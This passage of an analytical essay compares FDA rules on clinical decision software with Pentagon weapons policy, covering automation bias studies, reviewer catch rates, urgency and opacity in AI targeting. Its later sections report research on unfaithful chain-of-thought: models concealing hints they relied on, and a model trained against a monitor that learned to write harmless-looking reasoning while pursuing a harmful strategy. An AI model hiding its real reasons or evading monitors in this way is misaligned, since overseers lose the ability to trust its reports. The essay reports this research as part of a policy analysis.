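This is the most encouraging evidence for military review, and Kahn and colleagues call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They suggest that the cadets' training helped but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. But the task was much easier to check than a nomination in case C, because everything the cadets needed was in one picture. The cadets also answered before they saw the advice, so they had an opinion of their own to defend, while the officer in case C has no earlier opinion about a stranger the program has just nominated.

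Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the count included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Still, people do sometimes reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

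The cadets' behavior also bears on the FDA's third recommendation, to describe how developers validated the method. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 percent). Members of the public in the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Information about testing can therefore influence users who know how to interpret it. But in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was as likely to be wrong as the other one, so users who take validation seriously also need someone to check that it is genuine.

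### Reviewing a language model's advice

Newer trials use language models, whose fluent answers may be harder to doubt than a category on a scale. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint from August 2025, tested whether training protects doctors who are free to ignore the model. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. About 70 percent of participants consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

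General training evidently did not enable these physicians to recognize all the bad advice, but it may still help people benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors are also trained in AI literacy.

The experiment closest to criterion 4 gave doctors evidence and required them to review it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recruited 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited. The physicians rated whether each source supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers with the model's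 help, but also abandoned 23 correct ones.

The 23 reversals were related to whether the model's sources seemed to support its wrong answer. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 percent) if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8 percent) if at least one did. These numbers are small, and because the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, the second group of questions may have been more confusing. Still, the gap is wide, and laziness cannot explain it, because every physician had to rate the sources.

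Chanda and colleagues' result is a problem for any rule that relies on showing users the evidence. A doctor who reads a source can usually tell whether it appears to agree with the program, but may not notice that it is outdated or concerns a different kind of patient. Similarly, an officer who checked a recommendation against an old map that marks a school as a barracks would come away more confident in the mistake.

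Other experiments found lower rates of error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, with AI support in 560 assessments. In 38 of these, or about 7 percent, they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. That rate understates how often wrong advice misled them, because many of the 560 assessments involved no wrong advice. The experts switched to the AI's answer in only 67 assessments, and these switches introduced more errors (38) than they corrected (29).

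Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, though the notes could also look alike because the doctors paid it little attention. The trial does not establish how they would have responded to a serious mistake by the chatbot.

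The difference between these results is probably due in part to how hard the advice is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on medical education, notes that users defer more to a program as its output becomes harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong advice. If the same is true of officers, they are more likely to accept wrong advice in case C. A cadet can compare a wing with a picture in seconds, but an officer would need hours with call records and some knowledge of the families involved to check whether a man belongs to an armed group.

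The reviewer may also add little even when the program is good. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials of physicians working with AI, published from 2024 to 2026. In the latest, AI help improved diagnosis whether the doctor consulted it before or after forming an opinion, but the doctor and the AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In a 2025 trial on patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than doctors without it, and they also did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Averages like these can hide a few disasters that only a human would have prevented. But the results undermine the assumption that human review must make a good program safer, and they make the program's accuracy more important.

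Finally, an officer may skip review because of orders rather than bias. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Abraham's sources described roughly this problem with Lavender, and a better display would not have solved it.

### A thousand nominations

The effect of review on the final list of targets depends on the catch rate, which is the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject. Suppose a program nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. The number of mistakes that reviewers approve is:

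wrong approvals = nominations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If reviewers catch 30 percent of the 100 incorrect nominations among 1,000, they approve the other 70 (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.7). If they catch 80 percent, they approve 20. The table assumes for now that reviewers approve all 900 correct nominations.

| | Reviewers catch 30% | Reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations rejected | 30 | 80 |
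| Wrong nominations approved | 70 | 20 |
| Total approved | 970 | 920 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 7.2% | 2.2% |

Both columns have the same program, the same error rate and a human in the loop, but one set of reviewers approves three and a half times as many mistakes as the other.

The experiments do not show which column is closer to military practice. If officers did only as well as the radiologists in the 2023 experiment when the advice was wrong, inexperienced officers would catch about 20 of the 100 errors and very experienced officers about 46. The cadets' results look much better but cannot be converted directly into a catch rate, because a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI was not counted as following it.

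A test of reviewers should measure the share of correct nominations they reject as well as the share of errors they catch. If 100 of 1,000 nominations were wrong, a reviewer who rejected every nomination would catch all 100 errors, and one who tossed a coin would catch about 50 while also rejecting about 450 correct nominations. Commanders would soon overrule or bypass either reviewer.

The catch rate can also fall as the program improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose developers halve the program's errors, from 100 to 50 per thousand, and officers trust it more as a result, so their catch rate drops from 80 to 50 percent. They would then approve 25 wrong targets instead of 20. At any catch rate below 60 percent, they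 would approve more wrong targets than before the improvement.

For these reasons a military has to measure the catch rate with the officers who will use the program. It cannot infer the rate from the program's accuracy, the quality of its display or the existence of an approval step. One way to measure it is to plant wrong nominations in an exercise, as the ChatGPT trial planted errors in its advice, and count how many the officers reject. About 50 planted errors would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 30 percent from one of 80 percent.

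The planted errors would have to resemble the program's real ones. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians resisted 92 percent of the wrong answers that had no apparent support, but only about a third of those that seemed well supported. An exercise full of obvious mistakes, such as a tank in the middle of a lake, would produce a similarly high score. The errors most likely to get a school bombed are those that seem well supported because an old record agrees with a plausible label.

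## Time pressure

Catching a plausible error takes time. An officer may need ten minutes to find a current map and see that a supposed barracks is a school, but the decision may be due in two. The FDA and the Pentagon treat urgent decisions in opposite ways. Medical software loses its exemption from device law when the decision is urgent, while the Pentagon's directive lets some defensive weapons skip senior review if urgency and other conditions are met.

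### Urgent decisions under criterion 4

Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails criterion 4. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Exempt software has to let professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.
2. That review takes time.
3. Professionals who must act urgently are unlikely to have the time. Automation bias also gets worse, because they cannot properly consider other information.
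4. They will therefore rely primarily on the software.
5. The software is therefore a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it works.

Step 3 has exceptions because some advice takes only a moment to check. In one FDA example, a program flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. The program is exempt if it meets criterion 4, and a doctor can presumably read a potassium result in seconds. Another program, which estimates whether a patient already has digoxin poisoning and recommends an antidote, is a device, partly because the decision is urgent. Faruq and Deoras told developers that neither an alert nor an acute-care setting automatically makes software a device. The classification depends on whether the doctor has enough time to consider the basis for the advice.

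The FDA also gives pairs of examples that differ mainly in urgency. In the first pair, one program assigns patients with chronic low back pain to conservative treatment or a surgeon. The FDA intends to oversee a program that instead recommends care for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment. In the second pair, a program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA intends to oversee the same program if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

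The slower program in each pair is not exempt, but the FDA applies enforcement discretion to it because it fails only criterion 3. The faster program also fails criterion 4, so it does not receive that discretion.

In the 24-hour example, the doctor may not have a full day to read, because the predicted heart attack could happen within the next hour. Deoras added that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still meet criterion 4.

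At an FDA webinar in October 2022, Mark Sendak of Duke asked how developers could stay on the right side of this line. He suggested that a developer could make the program predict further ahead than the time a doctor needs to read the relevant literature, and asked whether the FDA had a number of hours or days in mind. Brendan O'Leary, an FDA official, replied that there was no single cutoff because it depended on the condition, the place in the health care system, and other factors. Covington notes that the 2026 revision did not give a definition either.

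One workable definition would be that a decision is time-critical if a competent user has less time than they need to examine the basis for the recommendation. Ten minutes may be plenty to check a box drawn around a tank but far too little to check a score built from months of phone records. Under this definition, which the FDA has not adopted, a better display could make a decision less time-critical without changing the deadline.

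### A limit that moved

The FDA's 2022 guidance counted urgency against software under two criteria. Under criterion 3, one of the four conditions was that the software must not support time-critical decisions. The FDA reasoned that software for such decisions directs a doctor's judgment instead of supporting it. Under criterion 4, the guidance already included the sentence about professionals lacking time for a review.

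The 2026 revision deleted the condition from criterion 3 but kept the sentence under criterion 4, where it added that the FDA considers urgency and the level of automation when it decides whether a user can review the basis for the advice.

The FDA's 2026 revision deleted the limit on urgent software from criterion 3, but the limit still applies. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), a law firm's alert, reported the deletion correctly but was wrong about its effect, saying that the FDA was "walking back these factors" and so allowing doctors to use more software that was not a device. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, from a consultancy, explains that the FDA's examples still classify urgent software as a device and that the exclusion now belongs to criterion 4. Within two days of the revision, National Law Review's *Ringing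 in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) had pointed out the new language under criterion 4 and warned that urgent software still ran a higher risk of being a device.

The move does give the limit a stronger legal basis. According to Covington, some critics of the 2022 guidance had objected that urgency was not part of the statutory criteria. Congress did not mention it in criterion 4 either, but lack of time directly affects whether a doctor can "independently review" anything. It has little to do with whether the software is making a recommendation, since software that advises giving an antidote at once is still making one.

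### Why the directive exempts fast defenses

The Department of Defense's directive gives no reasons for sparing operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but the argument probably goes like this:

1. Missiles can arrive too fast, or too many at once, for a person to approve each shot.
2. If the weapon waits for approval, the people it protects may die.
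3. The weapon attacks only equipment, in local defense, while an operator watches and can stop it. A mistake is therefore less likely to kill bystanders.
4. Testing, legal review and operator training are still compulsory.
5. The weapon may therefore fire without individual approval, and it does not need senior review.

The conclusion allows the weapon to fire by itself and to skip review, but steps 1 and 2 support only the first permission. A missile that arrives in 30 seconds is a good reason to let the weapon fire by itself, but it doesn't justify skipping a review that officials would hold in Washington long before the attack. If troops need a weapon too soon for that review, the directive already has a separate waiver for urgent military need.

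The case for skipping the review must therefore rest on steps 3 and 4. The directive's next exemption supports this reading. It covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and it is also limited to materiel targets, but it does not require the attack to be urgent.

Step 3 is weaker than it looks because equipment can have people inside. The Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 was full of passengers. Limiting a weapon to materiel targets restricts what its operators intend to hit, but they can still misidentify an aircraft carrying civilians.

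The two arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because both assume that a person cannot check each decision in time, and both rely on checks before use instead. Urgency brings clinical software that would otherwise get no active oversight under the ordinary device rules. Under the directive, urgency helps move a weapon from the top tier of review down to the ordinary tier, which still includes realistic testing. The main difference is that the FDA, which can refuse clinical software, is independent of the maker, while the military service that wants the weapon runs much of the testing. For major programs, though, a separate Pentagon office approves the operational test plans and evaluates the results.

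Case E, the missile defense system, therefore faces serious checks under either approach. Under the directive, it skips senior review while it defends a base with people on it. By the FDA's reasoning it would need oversight, because the operator has no time to examine the basis for each shot. (It would also fail criterion 3, since it acts instead of advising.)

Case C, the program that scores people, is where the two approaches part.

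| | Under the directive | If the FDA's reasoning about urgency applied |
|---|---|---|
| Case E, defending a base with people on it | No senior review, but testing, legal review and training | Needs oversight |
| Case E, altered to attack people | Senior review as well | Needs oversight |
| Case C as separate software, two minutes per person | Outside, if not part of a weapon system | Needs oversight |
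| Case C as separate software, several days per person | Outside, if not part of a weapon system | Urgency is no obstacle, but the officer must still be able to examine the basis |

The directive's exemption is for tested weapons that shoot at equipment during an attack. Nobody could use it to defend the third row, where someone approves people from a list as targets in two minutes, using software that the directive does not require anyone to test.

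### What happened with sepsis alerts

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a good test of the FDA's concern because delaying treatment is dangerous. Prompt fluids and antibiotics are associated with fewer deaths, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The FDA classifies a sepsis alarm as a device that supports time-critical decisions. Hundreds of US hospitals nevertheless adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which came with their electronic records and repeatedly updated each patient's risk of sepsis.

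Wong and colleagues tested the first version in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives their main results: an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33 percent and a positive predictive value of 12 percent. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not, so guessing at random would give 0.5. For every 100 patients the model flagged, about 12 had sepsis, and about 24 other patients with sepsis got no alert.

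Other hospitals obtained very different results with the same model. Across outside evaluations, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A military should expect similar variation if it tests a targeting aid in one region and uses it in another.

These studies tested the software but not the doctors using it. The FDA worries that hurried professionals will follow wrong advice, but nurses who get seven false alarms for every true one may learn to ignore the alerts. They may also watch patients less closely when the model has not flagged them, which is another form of automation bias. The 2021 results therefore support outside testing of urgent software, the FDA's remedy, more than they support its theory of how urgency causes harm.

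Epic has since replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated version 2 in 227,091 hospital stays across four US health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a large improvement, but the study still found a low positive predictive value, a heavy alert burden and wide variation between institutions. It recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

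A model can have a good AUC even if few of its alerts are correct, because most patients do not have sepsis. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients develop it, and a model flags 32 of them along with 15 percent of the other 960. That makes 32 true alerts and 144 false ones, so only 18 percent are correct. A program that searched a whole population for a few hundred fighters would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse.

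Bayesian Health announced in May 2026 that the FDA had cleared its sepsis monitor through the 510(k) route, and called it the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to get that clearance. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for the device. If the company is right about being first, hospitals used continuously updated sepsis alerts for at least five years before any such product went through that review. The FDA had a rule for urgent software during much of that time, but the rule did not keep a weak model out of hundreds of hospitals.

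### Urgency, volume and tempo

An officer may have only two minutes to review a nomination because an enemy launcher is about to fire, or because the program has added 300 nominations to the queue and the commander wants them cleared by evening. The officer can examine equally little in either case. Nobody on the officer's side can postpone the launch, but the commander could add reviewers, set the program to nominate fewer targets or accept a later deadline.

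One way to separate the two is to ask what would happen during an hour's delay. An incoming missile would hit its target, and a mobile launcher might fire and drive away. A building labeled as a command post would normally still be there. A person on case C's list might or might not still be there, and in that case software can itself create urgency. If Abraham's sources are right about "Where's Daddy?", the system that alerted the Israeli military when a marked person came home, each alert gave officers a limited time to strike because the military had chosen to attack people at home.

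The distinction is not always clear. Better sensors find more launchers that are about to move, and having to make 50 urgent decisions at once is also a problem of volume. An enemy can also force quick decisions, which is why the directive mentions saturation attacks. But the volume in such an attack comes from the enemy's missiles, while the length of a list of nominations depends largely on how the military sets its own software.

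The FDA's rule covers urgency caused by the patient's condition but does not clearly cover time pressure from a heavy workload. In its examples of exempt software, the agency assumes that the intended user "is expected to have sufficient time". A doctor with 40 patients waiting might spend 90 seconds on the kidney program's treatment list, but the program would still not be a device, because its maker offered it for non-urgent decisions. If the Pentagon copied this rule word for word, a program that nominated fixed buildings as targets could count as non-urgent even if officers approved a building every 20 seconds.

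### Minutes for each nomination

The time available for review follows from a simple formula:

minutes per review = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ (nominations × reviews of each nomination)

Suppose 20 reviewers, the number of staff in the Maven exercises, each work 12 hours and share 1,000 nominations. They have 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes for each nomination. If two people must review every nomination, each of them has 7.2 minutes. These figures assume that nobody takes a break, attends a briefing or does any other work.

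The table pairs the same 20 reviewers with paces that officials and researchers have reported. The first three rows assume that each reviewer works one 12-hour shift per day, and the last assumes that all 20 are on duty at once.

| Pace | One review each | Two reviews each |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran (about 342 a day) | 42 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 6,000 targets in the first 13 days (about 460 a day) | 31 minutes | 16 minutes |
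| 1,000 targets in a day, roughly the reported first day | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour, the Army's ambition | 1.2 minutes | 0.6 minutes |

These figures are illustrative and do not estimate how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. The number of people who reviewed those targets does not appear to be public, and it may have been far more than 20. Analysts may have examined many of the targets years before the war. But the table counts only targets struck, and reviewers must also review the nominations they reject. If they rejected half, they would have half as long for each nomination.

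Whether 14.4 minutes is enough depends on the nomination. It is probably more than enough for a photograph of a tank in open country. If a proper check of one person in case C took three hours, 20 reviewers could check 80 people in a shift, and the other 920 would have to wait or go through without a proper check.

Reviewers also don't have to divide their time equally. If 900 of the 1,000 nominations were simple and took five minutes each, 99 minutes would remain for each of the other 100. This is the best answer to objections based on volume alone. But someone has to decide which nominations are simple. If the software does the sorting, reviewers may spend only five minutes on its most convincing mistakes.

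### The case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to want fast decisions. If a launcher fires rockets at a base and can drive off within ten minutes, an hour of review may let it escape and fire at the soldiers there again. Speed can also spare civilians. A truck carrying missiles might cross empty desert for ten minutes before it enters a town, and quick approval would let the strike happen in the desert. If a drone sees children arrive near a target, relaying that information quickly can also stop an attack.

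Slower human judgment is not always safer either. According to the US Navy's investigation, the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for a descending fighter, although the Aegis system had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder signal. The crew would have done better to rely on the system's data.

These arguments are strong for targets that are moving or about to attack, but much weaker for fixed buildings, which make up a large part of many air campaigns. The school in Minab was a fixed building. It isn't publicly known how long anyone had to check it, so the strike cannot be blamed on haste, but a building's location would not normally force a decision within minutes.

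Faster software does not necessarily give anyone more time to think. If a program cuts the preparation of a target from 60 minutes to 10, the staff could spend the other 50 minutes examining that target or preparing five more. Officials have described Maven's contribution in Iran mostly by the number of targets struck, which suggests that at least some of the saved time went into preparing more targets. Waiting can also provide information, since a day of watching a house may reveal a family that a photograph does not.

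Doctors also need to act quickly, because a patient with sepsis may die if treatment comes too late. The FDA's approach does not slow treatment, since the maker has to produce its evidence before hospitals use the alert. Testing a targeting aid in advance would likewise not use any of the officer's two minutes. Troops would instead wait longer for a new program or a retrained model, which could be harmful if the old model was failing in the snow.

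## Opacity

Software is opaque to someone who lacks an understandable, checkable explanation of how it reached an output. More time does not help an officer without such an explanation, because the officer has nothing to examine. The same program can be opaque to the officer who approves a strike and clear to the engineer who built it, so the remedy depends on why the officer lacks an explanation.

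### Three reasons for a missing account

Sometimes nobody can explain why an AI system produced a particular output. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, contrasts newer systems with Aegis and Patriot, which follow fixed if-then instructions that engineers can trace. Developers instead give a neural network examples, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit. Even if they published all those numbers, an officer would still not know why the network labeled a building a command post.

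In other cases the maker can explain how its software works but keeps the explanation secret. NarxCare's opioid risk scores are proprietary, so a doctor cannot check one, even if the formula is simple. The maker could solve this by disclosing the formula, either publicly or to an inspector under a confidentiality agreement, though in the second case doctors would have to trust the inspector.

Third, the account may exist but rest on secret intelligence. For example, a building may be on the list because of an informant's report that the officer is not allowed to read. Disclosing the report would help here too, but it could get the informant killed. Someone with the right clearance can sometimes read it on the officer's behalf. Military secrecy can also cover the program itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI systems, relies partly on educated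 guesswork because so much about the systems' design is classified.

Case C, the program that scores people, could have all three problems at once.

| Reason for the opacity | Example in case C | Would disclosure cure it? | Who could still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained workings | A neural network turns months of phone records into a score of 87 | No | Testers who compare the scores with people whose status they already know |
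| Trade secrecy | The company will not reveal which records count, or how much | Yes | An inspector bound to confidentiality |
| Classified sources | An intercepted call raised the score, but the officer may not hear it | Yes, but only for people with access | A cleared analyst |

If the company published its network, the trade secret would be gone, but the network's workings would remain unexplained. Partial disclosure still has some value. Drawing on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, Wood and colleagues list the inputs to Lavender's scores as phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of residence. An officer who knew this could ask whether a man had moved four times because he was hiding or because bombs had destroyed his homes, but still would not know how much the moves had added to the man's score.

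### A mammography program that fails without any urgency

The FDA does not disqualify software for being complex or proprietary. Its guidance lists machine learning, expert panels and pooled clinical studies among the methods a developer might describe. The FDA asks for a plain-language description and does not expect doctors to redo the calculation. In one example that qualifies, a program recommends follow-up for lung patients based on their step counts. It shows the patient's average beside those of similar patients and flags days with missing data, which helps the doctor judge the recommendation.

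The FDA's example of a program for follow-up after a mammogram fails through opacity alone, because nothing is urgent and the doctor has enough time and training. Suppose the program suggests an extra ultrasound for a particular woman. Her doctor runs into three gaps in what the developer discloses:

1. **Inputs.** If the woman's mother had breast cancer, the program may have counted that already or missed it completely, so the doctor does not know whether to give it extra weight.
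2. **Datasets.** The developer does not disclose how many of its 100,000 cases came from each of the 10 sites, or how the patients varied in breast density or ethnicity. If 90,000 cases came from one hospital, having 10 sites would mean little.
3. **Key variables.** The doctor might reasonably reject the suggestion if it rested on age alone, and accept it if it rested on dense tissue, but cannot tell which it was.

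The developer could close the first two gaps by publishing facts it presumably has. How it could close the third depends on the program. If the program is a short formula, the developer can print the weights. If it is a neural network, the developer needs a separate method to estimate what mattered, and that estimate can be wrong.

The FDA's objection applies even if the program gives good advice. The developer's performance figures are based on cancers that later imaging and biopsies detected, and they may be excellent. Because the program is a device, the FDA can demand the evidence that the doctor never saw.

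### Explanations and mistakes

The medical rule assumes that a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation has a fair chance of noticing when they are bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0 percent of the time.

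They then received predictions from an ordinary AI model in three cases and from a deliberately biased model in three others. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. About half of the participants also saw a heatmap, which colors the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with no AI.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
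|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The margin of error allows for anything from a small harm to a benefit of 7 points. Even with heatmaps, participants did clearly worse than with no AI.

The result is more troubling because the explanations were not misleading. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age. But a heatmap shows only where a model found its evidence, not why that evidence counted, so a clinician had to notice that the colored area was outside the lungs, work out that the model was responding to age, and then discount its prediction.

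Heatmaps may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and to 88.5 percent when heatmaps were added, but the second gain was not statistically significant. Other kinds of explanation might do better. In another study in the review, 118 people preferred explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the AI to reach a different answer, rating them higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

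Some studies that found benefits from explanations did not test them with incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but all the advice in the study was correct, so anything that made participants more willing to agree would have raised their scores. Warnings are simpler and may work better against errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which participants classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and warnings reduced how much of its bias they adopted. However, someone must measure how often a program errs before a warning can state it honestly.

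### Whether a language model's reasons are the real ones

A heatmap at least comes from a calculation on the model that made the prediction. A language model writes its explanation as it writes everything else, by producing likely text. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This often improves the answer, and it looks like a record of how the model reached it. Companies sell language models to militaries partly on the promise that the models can explain their output. Wood and colleagues note that suppliers advertise "narrative explanations", and that Palantir offers a product whose users can ask in plain English for clarification of its output.

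Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's chain of thought is not enough by itself to explain its answer. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how they worked together. It does not have to mention every internal calculation, but a step was not a real reason if replacing it with its opposite would give the same answer.

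To test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a suggested answer in the prompt. When the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In tests of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It produced a tidy derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity revealed that it had worked backward from the hint and invented an intermediate value to fit.

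Those two models date from early 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best. Training methods and model family predicted this rate better than size did. Because faithfulness varies this much between models, a military could compare products on it before buying one.

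Young also compared the models' working notes with the answers they gave to users. A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the notes but only 28.6 percent of the answers. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, though brevity could explain part of it, since the answers are much shorter than the notes. In either case, a user who reads only the answer will usually not see the hint acknowledged.

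Stated reasons may still have some value despite these numbers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research suggesting that when a text omits a hint, it may be incomplete because the model had a limited budget for writing, and the rest of it may not be false. The rates also depend on how researchers score the texts. Young applied three scoring methods to the same cases and got overall rates almost 13 points apart. Planted hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, less often in models trained to reason at length.

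The best evidence in favor of models' explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which a second model read the first model's explanation and tried to predict how the first would answer a related question, such as one about a slightly different heart patient. The explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study, so they carry information about what a model will do. This is compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation can be useful on average and still leave out the one factor that misled the model.

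The difficulty of the task probably matters as well. According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't reach the answer without it, but a model may keep writing long after it has reached its answer. The model's account of its reasoning might therefore be more trustworthy for a hard logistics problem than for a quick judgment about what a building is.

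Despite these doubts, many researchers rely on the reasons a model states. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7 percent relied on it as a true account of the model's reasoning. Of the 35 medical AI papers, 14 did so.

### A plan for a warehouse

Suppose the language-model planner in case D proposes bombing a warehouse at 2 a.m., citing truck traffic and an intercepted message. Its files also contain a five-year-old list that calls the building an arms depot. If the planner behaves like the models in the hint experiments, the old list could have led it to choose the warehouse, even though its explanation doesn't mention the list.

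A commander who checks the explanation will find that the trucks and the message are real. The commander can judge from the documents whether they justify a strike, regardless of how the planner chose the warehouse. In this respect, unfaithful reasons do less damage than one might expect. The planner is still useful if it finds good evidence, just as a lawyer's argument can be sound whatever first made the lawyer take the case.

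The danger is that the planner may leave out evidence against the target. If it started from an old label, it may have chosen reports that fit that label and skipped others, such as one describing flour deliveries. Under the FDA's guidance, the inputs to a recommendation should not omit material information, but a commander reading a fluent paragraph has no way to notice an omission. The display would need to include the evidence against the target and the date of every label, ideally from a search that does not rely on the planner's choice of reports.

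Somebody with time and access can also run the planner again without the old list. If the warehouse drops out of the plan, the label was decisive. Repeating this with a few hundred past cases would show how often stale labels determine the proposals, and how often the planner reports that they did. The testers would want to see the planner's working notes, where Young found most of the acknowledgments, but the maker might regard those notes as a trade secret.

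A developer's attempts to reduce opacity could also make it worse. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that passed a monitor, and the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing a harmful strategy. If a company trained its planner on officers' ratings of its explanations, the planner might produce explanations that officers like but that contain very little information about the targets.

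### Accuracy in place of explanation

A rival view in medical ethics holds that proven accuracy can substitute for an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and why lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, based on a theory of the disease that clinical trials later proved wrong. On this view, a hospital that prefers a program it can explain to one that finds more tumors is accepting avoidable deaths in order to have an explanation. It should instead ask for evidence that the program works at a specific task, and use it only for that task.

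The usual reply is that a doctor has to interpret a program's output before patients can benefit from its accuracy, so a slightly less accurate program that doctors understand might save more lives. This may be true, but the heatmap experiments are a reason not to assume it. A hospital or a military could find out for a given tool by testing the more accurate version and the easier-to-understand version with the people who will use them.

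The case for accuracy is strong where the evidence is good, and the evidence has to meet three conditions.

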